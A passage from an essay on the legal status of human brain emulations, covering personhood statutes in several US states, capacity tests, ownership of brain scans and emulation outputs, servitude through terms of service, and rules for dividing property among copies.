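Another speaker, the attorney John Didon, suggested a solution that wouldn't change the definition of death. People who had tried to leave money to their future selves had run into trouble with their families, so he proposed a long-lasting trust with a clause that disinherits any beneficiary who challenges it. Helen could leave her house to such a trust, and human trustees could spend the rent on running her emulation. But the emulation still wouldn't legally be a person, and it couldn't sue the trustees if they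 stopped paying.

### Birth and species

If Helen is dead, her emulation might still qualify as a new person. Under section 8 of title 1 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2002, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal statutes include every infant member of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive, which means leaving the mother's body and showing signs of life. An emulation doesn't fit this description, but the definition doesn't exclude it, because "include" leaves room for other persons, and section 1 of the same title lists companies among them.

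Rothblatt accepts that a new person can arise only by being born, but she doesn't think birth requires a mother. She calls the start of a mind inside a computer "cyber-ectogenetics", after ectogenesis, which means development outside the womb. The federal definition of live birth rules out counting this as a birth for the purposes of section 8. Even where a law's wording allowed it, the result would be odd, because a birth certificate dated to the start-up would make the emulation of a seventy-year-old teacher a newborn, unable to sign most contracts for eighteen years.

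Some state definitions depend on species more than on birth. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* compares laws against AI personhood with laws about embryos, and notes that Utah's code gives the unborn the same right to life as the born. According to LegiPlex, a 2025 Tennessee bill originally defined a human being as "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", from fertilization onwards. That definition would have included an embryo that had not yet grown a brain but excluded an emulation with all of Helen's memories. Legislators dropped it before passing the bill.

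An emulation that claims to be Helen can argue that it meets the requirement of birth, because Helen was born to human parents. Its case for meeting the species requirement is weaker, because biologists sort organisms into species and, as Olson pointed out, no organism moves into the computer.

### Laws against personhood for AI

In 2022 Idaho became the first US state to pass a nonpersonhood statute, as *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) calls such laws. The statute bars "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" from receiving personhood in Idaho. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman, a law professor, opposes such laws and argues that they conflict with the usual legal understanding of a person, which already covers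 companies, ships and towns. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's statute, told a committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", yet companies remain legal persons in Utah.

Idaho's statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status*, doesn't define "artificial intelligence." Helen's emulation could argue that its intelligence isn't artificial, because engineers copied it from a woman and designed none of it. It could also argue that it isn't asking Idaho to *grant* it personhood, only to let it remain a person, as Helen had been all her life. A judge could reply that it is a program running on manufactured chips, and that if "artificial intelligence" doesn't describe it, "inanimate object" does. The outcome might depend on whether the judge thought the emulation was Helen.

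Utah's statute, which took effect in May 2024, leaves an emulation less room to claim personhood. It bars any governmental entity from granting *or recognising* legal personhood in artificial intelligence (Utah Legislature, 2024), so arguing that Helen was already a person doesn't get around the ban. According to Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes*, "governmental entity" includes the courts and the legislature, and "human being" means a member of *Homo sapiens*. The statute defines "land" and "body of water" but not artificial intelligence, so the emulation could still argue that it isn't one.

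Tennessee law could not treat an emulation as a person under a statute that, according to the law firm Orrick, took effect on 23 April 2026. As FastDemocracy summarises it, "person" in the state's code doesn't include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, "a software program", computer hardware or any type of machine. An emulation is a software program, whatever else it may be. The sponsors had other concerns, which the Tennessee House GOP lists in the title of *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But judges usually start with the words of a statute, which are clear here.

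Tennessee's exclusion is also narrower than Utah's in that it only defines one word in the state's code, while Utah's statute forbids public bodies to recognise personhood at all. Legislators in either state could pass a law protecting emulations by name, but Utah's would first have to repeal or override the ban.

The most detailed text is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that has not become law. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. Helen's lawyer could point out that her emulation is not a simulation in the neuroscientists' sense. A judge would more likely give "simulating" its everyday meaning, especially since the definition also covers AI of every kind.

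Ohio would declare Helen's emulation nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law, even if neuroscientists agreed that it was conscious. It couldn't remarry Helen's widower, hold title to her house or open a bank account. Anything it earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing or running it. If it harmed someone, the victim could sue its owner or user but not the emulation.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the Ohio bill's sponsor, when asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, answered "imago dei", meaning that human beings bear God's image. That answer clearly separates a person from a chatbot, but it is less helpful for a program copied from a person's brain. Other sponsors had a more practical worry. Oklahoma's wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI, and whoever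 hosts an emulation could blame it just as easily.

Ohio's bill had hearings in October and November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*) and was still in a House committee in April 2026. It lapses at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March. The last action listed for it is dated 21 April (LegiList, *HB 3546*, 2026), and HPPR reported in June that nearly all the state's attempts to regulate AI had stalled (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

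The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* closely followed Utah's list of things excluded from legal personhood, down to weather and astronomical objects. A later bill in the state's Senate stalled after two Republicans cited President Trump's order against burdensome state AI laws. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports that they feared losing almost $90 million in federal money for rural internet access. They may have had no objection to the idea itself.

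The Regulatory Review counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed such laws. Its count includes North Dakota, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person". None of these laws and bills expires, requires a review of the science, or distinguishes today's AI from whatever comes later. An emulation first run in 2125 could therefore be subject to a rule that legislators wrote a century earlier about chatbots.

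Courts could remove some of these obstacles. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, sued Utah in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the statute is vague and unconstitutional, and objects in part that legislators have taken a question away from judges. The case was still pending in June 2026. A victory would allow Utah's judges to consider an emulation's claim but would not oblige them to accept it.

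The US Constitution also overrides state law. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, no state may deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process. Federal judges would have to decide for themselves whether Helen's emulation was a person in that sense. If they decided it was, Tennessee's definition couldn't take the protection away.

### A test of capacities

Outside the states that have passed such laws, a judge or legislature could base personhood on what an emulation can do instead of what it is made of. The law professor Hubbard proposed a test based on capacities in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011). He imagines a university's computer system announcing to everyone on campus that it is now a person. It offers 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep, and refuses to be property. Hubbard separates two claims in this message. One is that the machine has the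 capacities that make humans persons, and the other is that anything with those capacities has a right to own itself.

He would accept the second claim unless there were a very good reason not to, and he would test the first by looking for three capacities:

1. The machine can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication.
2. It has a sense of being a self and cares about carrying out its plan for its life.
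3. It can live in a community with other persons, on the basis of mutual self-interest if nothing more.

The argument comes from Locke, who thought that every human being has "a property in his own person" and described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same at different times and places. Locke's description doesn't mention a body. Hubbard concludes that if a liberal society bases self-ownership on these capacities, it can't deny self-ownership to a machine that has them just because the machine isn't human.

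A good emulation of Helen would pass easily. It could hold a conversation, would want to go on living and see its grandchildren, and would get on with the neighbours about as well as she did. A poor emulation might fail, and so might a perfect emulation of someone with advanced dementia. Humans with dementia remain persons without passing any test, so an emulation would have to meet a standard that its original never had to.

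A more serious problem is that Hubbard tests machines by their behaviour. Language models can already engage in complex communication, and one trained on millions of human autobiographies could describe a plan for its life without having one. For an emulation, there would be better evidence than conversation, because engineers could show that its answers come from the same processes that produced Helen's. A test that ignored this difference might give chatbots the status that legislators in Idaho and Tennessee were determined to deny them. Hubbard might accept that, since he wrote the test for machines of any origin, but it makes his proposal harder to pass into law.

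Hubbard argues only for self-ownership and leaves wider civil and political rights for later. If Helen's emulation passed the test, it would own itself, but as a new person it would have no claim to the house or anything else Helen had owned. It might also be unable to pay for the electricity it needs to run.

Hubbard considers humans with artificial parts separately from machines. Dave, who has monthly operations, would move from the first group to the second. He is legally a person at the start, so he would need a personhood test only if someone argued that he had stopped being one, and nobody is likely to test him between one operation and the next.

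### The example of companies

The law already treats companies as persons. They can own houses, sign contracts and sue, even though they were never born, belong to no species and have no minds. Legislators could give emulations the same rights, and emulations, unlike companies, have wishes of their own.

O'Keefe (2018) concluded in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds* that the way companies gained rights is probably not a useful model for digital minds. He expected to learn more from the history of groups that the law had left unprotected, such as formerly enslaved people, young children and animals. His doubt is well founded, because legislators made companies legal persons for the convenience of the people who invest in them and trade with them. A company acts only through human beings, and its shareholders can own it, sell it and close it down. An emulation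 with the same status would have a bank account but could still belong to someone who was free to shut it down. Helen's emulation would presumably consider protection from deletion more urgent than having a bank account.

A company might still be useful as a shell. Before she died, Helen could set one up to own the house and the computer, and arrange for her emulation to make the company's decisions. The company would be the legal person, so nobody would have to decide the emulation's legal status. Idaho's statute protects the status of companies that state law recognised before July 2022. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that the state's ban on AI personhood conflicts with the legal status of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI.

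The arrangement would be fragile, because whoever owned the shares, perhaps Helen's son, could vote to replace the management. Ohio's bill would rule it out by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company.

### A category of its own

Legislators could instead write a new law for emulations. *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) argues that the legal implications of granting personhood need attention before the technology arrives, and lists both emulated humans and artificial intelligences as candidates. A law for emulations alone could define an emulation by its origin in the scan of a particular human brain, which technicians could prove from their records. It would cover Helen's emulation without covering any chatbot, which might reassure the legislators who voted for the bans.

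A system's origin is easier to check than its capacities, but it is a poor guide to them. Under a test based on origin, a botched emulation that understood nothing would qualify as a person, while a newly built AI that thought and felt exactly as Helen did would not. Legislators could also require an emulation to be faithful to its original, but neuroscientists can't currently supply a standard for faithfulness.

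Rothblatt suggests a new document, the "beingness certificate". In her view, most revived versions of a person would keep that person's legal identity, even if several were running at once. A version that wanted a separate identity would go to court with psychologists' evidence that it had become sufficiently different from its predecessor. She compares this to divorce and thinks it could also be "no fault". But the procedure would help only versions that had changed enough from the original, so a perfectly faithful emulation of Helen would fail it. That emulation would instead have to persuade officials to cancel her death certificate, and the Uniform Determination of Death Act is an obstacle to that.

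A new category also needn't include full rights. Liebman describes Visa Kurki's "bundle theory", in which legal personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties. On this view, a legislature could protect an emulation from deletion now and leave property or voting rights for later. This might be easier to pass than full equality. But the later rights might never come, and Helen's emulation would then remain in a class with fewer rights than the woman it remembers being.

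The purpose of a new legal status affects which rights and duties it includes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for the damage they caused. The idea was to protect people whom robots might injure. A similar status for emulations would let Helen's neighbours sue her emulation, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the host from switching the emulation off.

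The Regulatory Review proposes a smaller change to the existing bans. Legislators could add an expiry date, or a clause requiring them to reconsider the bans if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had materially changed. Britain does something similar for animals, with a standing committee that advises Parliament as knowledge about their sentience develops. A running emulation would be a good reason for such a review, although the emulation's supporters would still have to win the vote that followed.

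### Signing for someone else

An emulation might have legal effects without being a person. Kauppi (2021) examines this possibility under Finnish law in *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology. Kauppi imagines a living user who has been scanned nondestructively and is sometimes unavailable. The emulation knows how the user thinks, so it accepts or refuses offers on the user's behalf without the user doing anything at the time.

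Kauppi concludes that people in Finland could already use an emulation to make agreements that don't require a physical document, a physical signature or witnesses. The emulation would count as a tool for declaring what its user wants, and the law would treat it like simpler software even though it can think. Kauppi admits that the tool is unusual. A will or a power of attorney has fixed contents, whereas an emulation can give different answers to the same question, as a person can. Kauppi therefore calls for testing to check that the emulation chooses as the user would.

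Suppose Helen had chosen a nondestructive scan and left her emulation in charge of her affairs while she spent a month in hospital. If the emulation agreed by email to rent out her house, then on Kauppi's analysis the agreement would bind Helen, and the emulation would not be a party to it. Nobody would need the emulation's consent, even if it had come to want the house for itself after a few weeks of running.

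## Who could own a brain scan, a running emulation and its work?

Kauppi analyses Helen's emulation as a tool for managing her affairs, and tools usually have owners. It is less clear what there would be to own. Technicians preserve Helen's brain and store a scan of it as data. Engineers write a program that turns the data into a running mind, a host supplies the machine, and the emulation may then write a novel. Under present law, a different person could control each of these, and some might have no owner.

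### The preserved brain

Courts in England and the United States have long held that nobody owns a corpse. In *Williams v Williams* (1882), an English judge ruled that a man couldn't leave his body to a friend in his will, because it wasn't his property. Executors and close relatives generally have only the right to keep a body until they bury or cremate it.

Skilled work can change this. In *Doodeward v Spence* (1908), the High Court of Australia let a showman recover the preserved body of a two-headed stillborn baby from the police, reasoning that someone's lawful work had made it more than a corpse awaiting burial. English judges reasoned similarly in 1998 when they upheld an artist's conviction for stealing anatomical specimens from the Royal College of Surgeons. A brain that technicians have fixed in chemicals and sliced thousands of times resembles those specimens, so a company could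 perhaps own the slices of Helen's brain even though nobody could have owned her body.

Judges in cryonics cases have mostly decided who controls the body. Orville Richardson had arranged for the cryonics organisation Alcor to preserve his head, but his brother and sister buried him when he died in 2009. The Iowa Court of Appeals sided with Alcor the next year because Richardson had validly donated his remains under the state's law on anatomical gifts. If Helen signs a valid donation, an American company therefore has a good chance of keeping her brain even if her children object. In England in 2016, a High Court judge let the mother of a dying fourteen-year-old arrange the preservation her daughter had asked for, but stressed that he was settling a family dispute, not approving cryonics. France's highest administrative court refused in 2006 to let a man keep his parents' bodies frozen. None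 of these courts considered who could use the information in a preserved brain.

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) comes closer to that question. John Moore's doctor removed his spleen to treat leukaemia, then used its cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court held that Moore had no property claim to the cells once they had left his body, but that he could sue the doctor for hiding a financial interest in them. If a court treated Helen's brain the same way, the company would have to disclose its interests before she signed, but if it disclosed everything, it might owe her family none of its profits.

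### The scan

Lawyers distinguish a disk, which someone can own, from the information on it. Harbinja's *Legal Nature of Emails* describes an English case, *Fairstar v Adkins* (2012), in which a company claimed to own work emails held by a former employee. The judge compared an email to a letter. Someone can own the paper and the ink, but it doesn't follow that anyone owns what the letter says. He added that the law on this wasn't settled, and the Court of Appeal later decided the dispute on other grounds.

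One reason for the rule is that using information doesn't use it up. If a technician secretly copies Helen's scan, the company still has the original. In *The Future of Machines*, Low, Wan and Wu think that people who talk about "owning" their data really want control over it. They also think the word leads to a circular argument: the data is mine because I should control it, and I should control it because it's mine.

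An American case suggests how a fight over the scan might end. After the marine Justin Ellsworth died in Iraq, Yahoo refused to let his family into his email account. According to Harbinja, the judge left the account with Yahoo but ordered it to give the family a CD with copies of the emails. That compromise was sensible for emails, but if a judge did the same with Helen's scan, her children and the company would each have a file from which they could start an emulation of her.

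English law traditionally divided personal property into things that someone can physically possess and rights that someone can enforce in court, such as debts. Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which has applied in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025, a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* gives crypto-tokens as the main example and explains that courts will decide what else belongs in the new category. McCay points out in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation* that the Act doesn't define the "thing" that someone can own.

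Crypto-tokens are designed so that nobody can spend the same one twice, but anyone with enough storage can copy a scan, so the old objection to owning information still applies to scans. The Act removes one reason for denying that Helen's scan is property, but it doesn't give a court any reason to decide that the scan is property.

Copyright can restrict copying even when nobody owns the information, but it requires an author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory because compiling it took no creativity. A brain scan has the same weakness, because it is supposed to record Helen's neurons exactly as they are, without creative choices by the technician. Helen didn't compose the wiring either, although a lifetime of learning shaped it. The company might have a claim to its labels and illustrations, and in Europe perhaps to the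 data as a database that was expensive to assemble. Otherwise it would have to rely on secrecy and on contracts, which don't bind strangers who find the file online.

### Laws on brain data

Privacy law can give people control over information without making them its owners. Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* quotes Daniel Zolnikov, the sponsor of Montana's neural privacy law, who wanted a hard line establishing that "you own this completely". The law is more modest, requiring companies to get people's consent before collecting the data and to let them delete it.

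Chile has gone further than most countries in protecting brain data. A 2021 amendment to its constitution covers brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, sued Emotiv, a Californian company whose headset records the brain's electrical activity. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, explain that Girardi had accepted Emotiv's standard terms and couldn't export his own recordings without a paid account. He also complained that the company kept users' data for research after they closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had consented and that its research data were anonymous. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset.

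According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the ruling doesn't clearly cover the scores and profiles that a company calculates from brain data. A bill with more detailed rules was still before Chile's lower house in April 2026. An emulation would be far more elaborate than a score, and it might itself object to deletion, the remedy that Girardi won. If BioDave, the man who went home after a nondestructive scan, demanded that the company delete his brain data, the company might have to delete his emulation, DigiDave.

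Most US laws on neural data would not cover the most important part of a scan. California's covers information generated "by measuring the activity" of the nervous system, and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) uses nearly the same words. These definitions would cover recordings made while Helen was alive, but not the map of her wiring, which would come from slices of a dead brain with no activity to measure. Colorado also protects "biological data", which includes a person's neural "compositions", but only if a company uses the data for identification. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that many consumer uses of neural data, if any, would meet this condition.

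Other states have followed. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) counts Vermont as the fifth with such a law, and Delaware has since added neural data to the categories that require opt-in consent, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*. From January 2028, a company in Vermont will need consent to process neural data and may use it only as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. Selling the data will require separate consent. But a transfer in a merger doesn't count as a sale, so a company that bought Helen's host could get her brain recordings without that consent.

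International guidance describes brain data more broadly. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology. A guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions explains that neural data includes information about the nervous system's structure as well as its activity, which would cover a map of Helen's synapses. Under the recommendation, governments should require an explicit opt-in or some other legal basis for collecting this data. The recommendation isn't legally binding, though Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that legislators might use it as a starting point.

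There is a good argument for the broader definition. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues think structural brain data should get more protection than functional data, because it can reveal lasting features of a person, while functional data may capture only a passing response. The American definitions do nearly the reverse, presumably because their drafters were thinking about headsets.

Even a better definition might not help Helen, because privacy laws mostly protect the living. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to dead people, though member states can make their own rules for them. If a doctor declares Helen dead before the scan starts, these laws may never cover it. What she signed while she was alive would then matter a great deal.

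### The program and the machine

An emulation also needs software that a scan doesn't supply, including the code that runs the neurons and connects them to a body. Engineers would write this software, so copyright would protect it like any other program. Harbinja discusses *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), in which an American court held that loading software into a computer's working memory makes a copy, even though that copy disappears when the power goes off. A host would therefore copy the engineers' program every time it started Helen's emulation. American law lets people who own their copy of a program load it, but software companies often grant only a licence. If the licence ran out, the host could infringe copyright by restarting her. A friend who ran her on a home computer could also be sued.

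The machine that runs an emulation is ordinary property. Its owner can sell it, and a lender might be able to seize it if the host went bankrupt. Buying the machine wouldn't transfer the copyright in the program, but the new owner could wipe the disks without it.

Gradual uploading makes even ownership of the hardware hard to settle. Each circuit that surgeons put into Dave's head starts out as a commercial product. Low and colleagues discuss the idea that a prosthesis becomes part of its wearer, much as a small object can lose its separate legal identity when someone attaches it to a larger one. They think this comparison still leaves the hard question of when two things have become one. Supporters of the idea mainly want better compensation for people whose prostheses get damaged, so Low and colleagues suggest that courts take mental distress more seriously instead.

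That might be enough for someone with a broken artificial leg, but not for Dave after his hundredth operation, because the manufacturer's product now does all his thinking. Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, argues more simply that if the law treats an artificial arm as part of someone's body, it should treat an artificial brain the same way. On that view, the manufacturer could sue Dave for unpaid bills but couldn't repossess the circuits.

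### The emulation's novel

Suppose Helen's emulation writes a novel that people want to read. Copyright would offer the best chance of earning money from it, but US copyright requires a human author.

In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture and named the machine that made it as the author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself, so the case didn't settle how much a human has to contribute. Knobbe Martens expects that any change will now have to come from Congress. But a refusal to hear an appeal sets no precedent, and Morgan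 Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court could still consider the human-authorship rule in another case.

If a judge treated Helen's emulation as a machine, the novel would have no copyright. The emulation's lawyer could reply that Thaler's machine had never been human, whereas the processes that wrote the novel used to run in Helen's head. Even if that persuaded a judge that Helen was the author, copyright normally lasts until seventy years after the author's death, and lawmakers did not write that rule for a novel begun five years after its author's funeral.

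If Helen left an unfinished novel, her children probably inherited the copyright in it. The emulation would remember what she had written and might want to finish the book, but anyone who published the result would need the children's permission.

The host might not own the new novel either. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discuss *Upload*, an Amazon comedy in which a company called Horizen runs the minds of the dead in a virtual world. Horizen owns whatever its residents create, including golf shots and prose. Marinotti and Lubin compare this with a case in which a court in Shenzhen, China, gave Tencent the copyright in a story written by its program.

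An American host couldn't count on the same result. If nobody is the author, nobody owns the novel, and anyone who gets a copy can print it. The host could still charge for access before the text leaked. By controlling what the emulation does, it could also profit from work that doesn't need copyright, such as answering customers' questions.

### Could someone own the emulation itself?

The argument for ownership is that an emulation is data and software running on a machine, and companies already own, license and sell those things. Low and colleagues describe the usual assumption that something is either a subject, which can have rights, or an object, which others can own, but never both. If the law doesn't recognise Helen's emulation as a person, then under that assumption it is an object.

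The argument against owning a running emulation starts from the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery in 1865. It provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States", except as punishment for a crime. It binds private owners as well as governments, and it doesn't specify whom it protects. An emulation's lawyer could argue that owning a mind that thinks, suffers and wants to leave is slavery, whatever the mind runs on.

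In 2012 a federal court in San Diego rejected a similar argument about animals. It dismissed a case that the campaign group PETA had brought on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, holding that the Thirteenth Amendment protects only human beings. The emulation has a better case than the orcas because it remembers growing up as a human being, and if the psychological theories of identity are right, it may be that person. A judge who thought it was a new mind modelled on Helen's could still follow the SeaWorld decision.

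Calling the emulation property doesn't settle whether owning it is slavery. Slaveholders' lawyers made the same argument about enslaved people, whom the law classed as property, and the Thirteenth Amendment was meant to end that. But the comparison doesn't prove that the emulation is a slave. Enslaved people were human beings, and nobody had to answer a hard question about consciousness to see what slavery did to them. Whether the emulation is a slave depends on whether it is conscious, because if it feels nothing, owning it is like owning a very good recording of Helen.

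A judge would also worry about the ruling's wider consequences. If the ban on slavery protected anything with human abilities, it might also cover newly built AI, and a great deal of ordinary software would become illegal to own. The emulation's lawyer could avoid this by basing the case on the emulation's human origin, but that argument would leave a newly built AI that was just as conscious without protection.

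Muzyka considers two legal categories between property and personhood. The law might treat an emulation like human remains, which relatives may keep but not desecrate. He imagines a family that switches on a dead relative for birthdays and holidays because they "just can't let go", and he thinks this could drive anyone insane. The law might instead protect emulations roughly as it protects livestock, by forbidding harmful alterations and limiting when an owner can dispose of one. Neither category would free Helen's emulation. Under the second, it would still have an owner, as livestock do, and Muzyka compares this category to the Roman description of a slave as a talking instrument.

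### Servitude by subscription

A host might not need to claim ownership of Helen, an emulated person, to control her. If it owned the machine, held the only copy of the scan and had the software licence, it could decide whether she ran, how fast and for whom, and it could set any other conditions in its terms of service.

The series *Upload* works this way, in Marinotti and Lubin's reading. Its hero, Nathan, accepts Horizen's terms while dying on a hospital trolley, and loses his legal personhood, his property and his right to make contracts. His girlfriend holds the account, so she controls what he buys, wears and eats. Horizen's customers are the living, who pay for access to the minds of people they love. If they stop paying, Horizen can delete those minds. The uploaded residents can't sue when the company breaks its promises, and the threat of deletion could force them to work without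 end. Marinotti and Lubin think the activists in the series, who campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded, should be worrying about the rights of people who already have been.

Nathan signed an adhesion contract, a standard form that the customer must accept whole or refuse. Marinotti and Lubin say that California's courts would uphold such terms today. Unequal bargaining power isn't enough to invalidate them, because the judge must also find that their effects are "overly harsh" or "one-sided". They argue that nothing that happens to an emulation can count as harsh if it isn't a person.

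They may be too pessimistic about this step. Nathan was a living man when he signed, and a judge could ask whether the bargain was fair to him then. A contract that takes someone's property and all future legal protection at the moment of death sounds one-sided. The more serious difficulty is finding someone to bring the case. Helen's executor might sue, but if her son were the executor and also held her account, he might prefer to leave the contract as it was.

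If a court recognised the emulation as a person, Helen's signature would give the host much less protection. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it easier to convict workers of fraud if they left before repaying an advance. The workers had agreed to the job, but the state couldn't use criminal punishment to force them to keep doing it. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Court defined involuntary servitude, for the purposes of criminal law, as work compelled by physical force, legal coercion or the threat of either. A host that told an emulation to answer emails or be deleted would be making something very like a physical threat.

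A host that only asked to be paid would be harder to judge, because running an emulation costs money and a company that cuts off service over unpaid bills isn't normally enslaving anyone. But a tenant who can't pay the rent can leave, while Helen's emulation could leave only if the host handed over her current state, another host accepted it and the engineers licensed their program to both hosts. Emotiv wouldn't let Girardi export his brain data unless he took out a paid account. That was an inconvenience for a headset user, but a similar restriction would prevent an emulation from moving to another host. A right to change hosts might therefore do more to prevent servitude than a declaration that nobody owns the emulation.

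### AI replicas of living people

Companies already sell AI replicas that outwardly resemble emulations. A replica learns from someone's messages, recordings or writings and answers as that person might. In *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (2024), Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues argue that the person it imitates should be its moral and legal owner, because it consists of their personal data. They criticise existing law for favouring whoever provides the technical infrastructure.

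Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026), in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, find that intellectual property, data protection, personality rights, contract and liability rules each cover only part of the issues these replicas raise. They propose combining legal rules with technical design, so that a replica keeps data private by default and the individual has "dominion" over it. They also say that replicas affect people's dignity and autonomy as well as their income.

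The aim is reasonable, but calling it ownership is open to the objection that Low and colleagues raise about data. My messages are also my friends' messages, and a replica depends on a model that engineers trained on other people's writing. It isn't clear why my contribution should make the whole replica mine. A right to stop others from running a replica of me would protect my reputation and privacy without anyone having to decide who owns it.

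Laws on neural data would rarely help here, since a company can build a replica without measuring anyone's brain. Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn a lot about people's minds from other data. Delaware's new law partly addresses this concern by treating inferences from ordinary data as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive category of information.

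Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick describe replicas as systems that "emulate" a person's knowledge or personality, but in the neuroscientists' terms these are simulations, like the language model trained on a diary. A company might sell Helen's children a replica as their mother, but it would contain nothing from her brain, no matter how many of her records it was trained on.

Giving people control over their replicas makes sense if a replica is like a talking portrait, with no interests of its own. The same rule applied to an emulation would make the scanned person the owner of another mind. BioDave would own DigiDave, since DigiDave consists entirely of data from BioDave's brain. If BioDave died, his heirs might inherit DigiDave with the rest of his property.

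## How could property, debts, guilt and votes be divided among copies?

BioDave could own his emulation, DigiDave, only if the law treated DigiDave as a thing. If legislators made every emulation a legal person, nobody would own DigiDave, but he would remember buying BioDave's house and marrying BioDave's wife, and he might want both back. A judge would have to decide what each can claim from the life they both remember.

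Most proposed rules for dividing property, debts, guilt and votes among copies come from economists and philosophers who needed a rule for some other argument, so it helps to apply them all to the same estate.

### Ten people and $600,000

In a hypothetical case, Nora owns property worth $700,000 and owes a bank $100,000, so she has $600,000 net. Technicians scan her without harming her and start two emulations from the scan, who call themselves Nell and Nina. All three remember earning the money. A month later, before anyone has divided it, Nina makes seven copies of herself.

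The simplest rule is that Nora keeps everything. Hanson (1994) makes a similar assumption in *If Uploads Come First*, where an emulated contract lawyer agrees to be copied. The lawyer keeps her painting, her spouse and her job, and the copy starts from scratch, perhaps owing money for the hardware she runs on. Under this rule Nora can't lose property by being scanned, and nobody can take her savings by making copies of her. But Nell gets nothing, although she remembers the years of saving as well as Nora does. The rule also doesn't settle who owns the property after destructive uploading, when Nora is dead and Nell and Nina are running.

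A judge might prefer equal shares per head. Before Nina copies herself, each of the three would get $200,000. After she makes seven copies, each of the ten would get $60,000, and Nina and her copies would have $480,000 in total. Nina herself would be poorer, so the rule rewards copying only if the eight pool their money or she cares about their total. Nora and Nell would each lose $140,000 either way, and their best defence would be to make copies too. If Nell also made seven, each of the seventeen would get about $35,300, and Nora, who made none, would have lost more than 80% of her original share.

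Equal shares per branch would prevent this. Inheritance lawyers already use such a rule, called *per stirpes*, under which the children of a dead heir divide that heir's share. Nina's branch would stay at $200,000, or $25,000 for each of the eight, and Nora and Nell would lose nothing.

The weakness is that the shares depend on where someone decides the branches begin. If the technicians had started Nell from the scan and then made Nina by copying Nell a second later, there would be two branches instead of three. Nora would get $300,000, and the two emulations $150,000 each. Nora would gain $100,000 because of the order in which the copies were made, even though the same three people would exist with almost exactly the same memories.

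| Rule | Nora | Nell | Nina and her seven copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original keeps everything | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares per head | $60,000 | $60,000 | $480,000 ($60,000 each) |
| Equal shares per branch | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 ($25,000 each) |

An early deadline would remove much of the difference between the last two rules. If a judge divides the money on the day the emulations start and allows no later claims, Nina gets $200,000 under either rule and has to provide for any copies out of that.

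### One legal person with ten bodies

The money wouldn't need dividing if the law treated all ten copies as a single legal person, as Rothblatt would by default. Rothblatt thinks conflicts between several running versions are no different from someone being "of two minds" or unable to decide between heart and head, which nobody takes to mean that they are two people.

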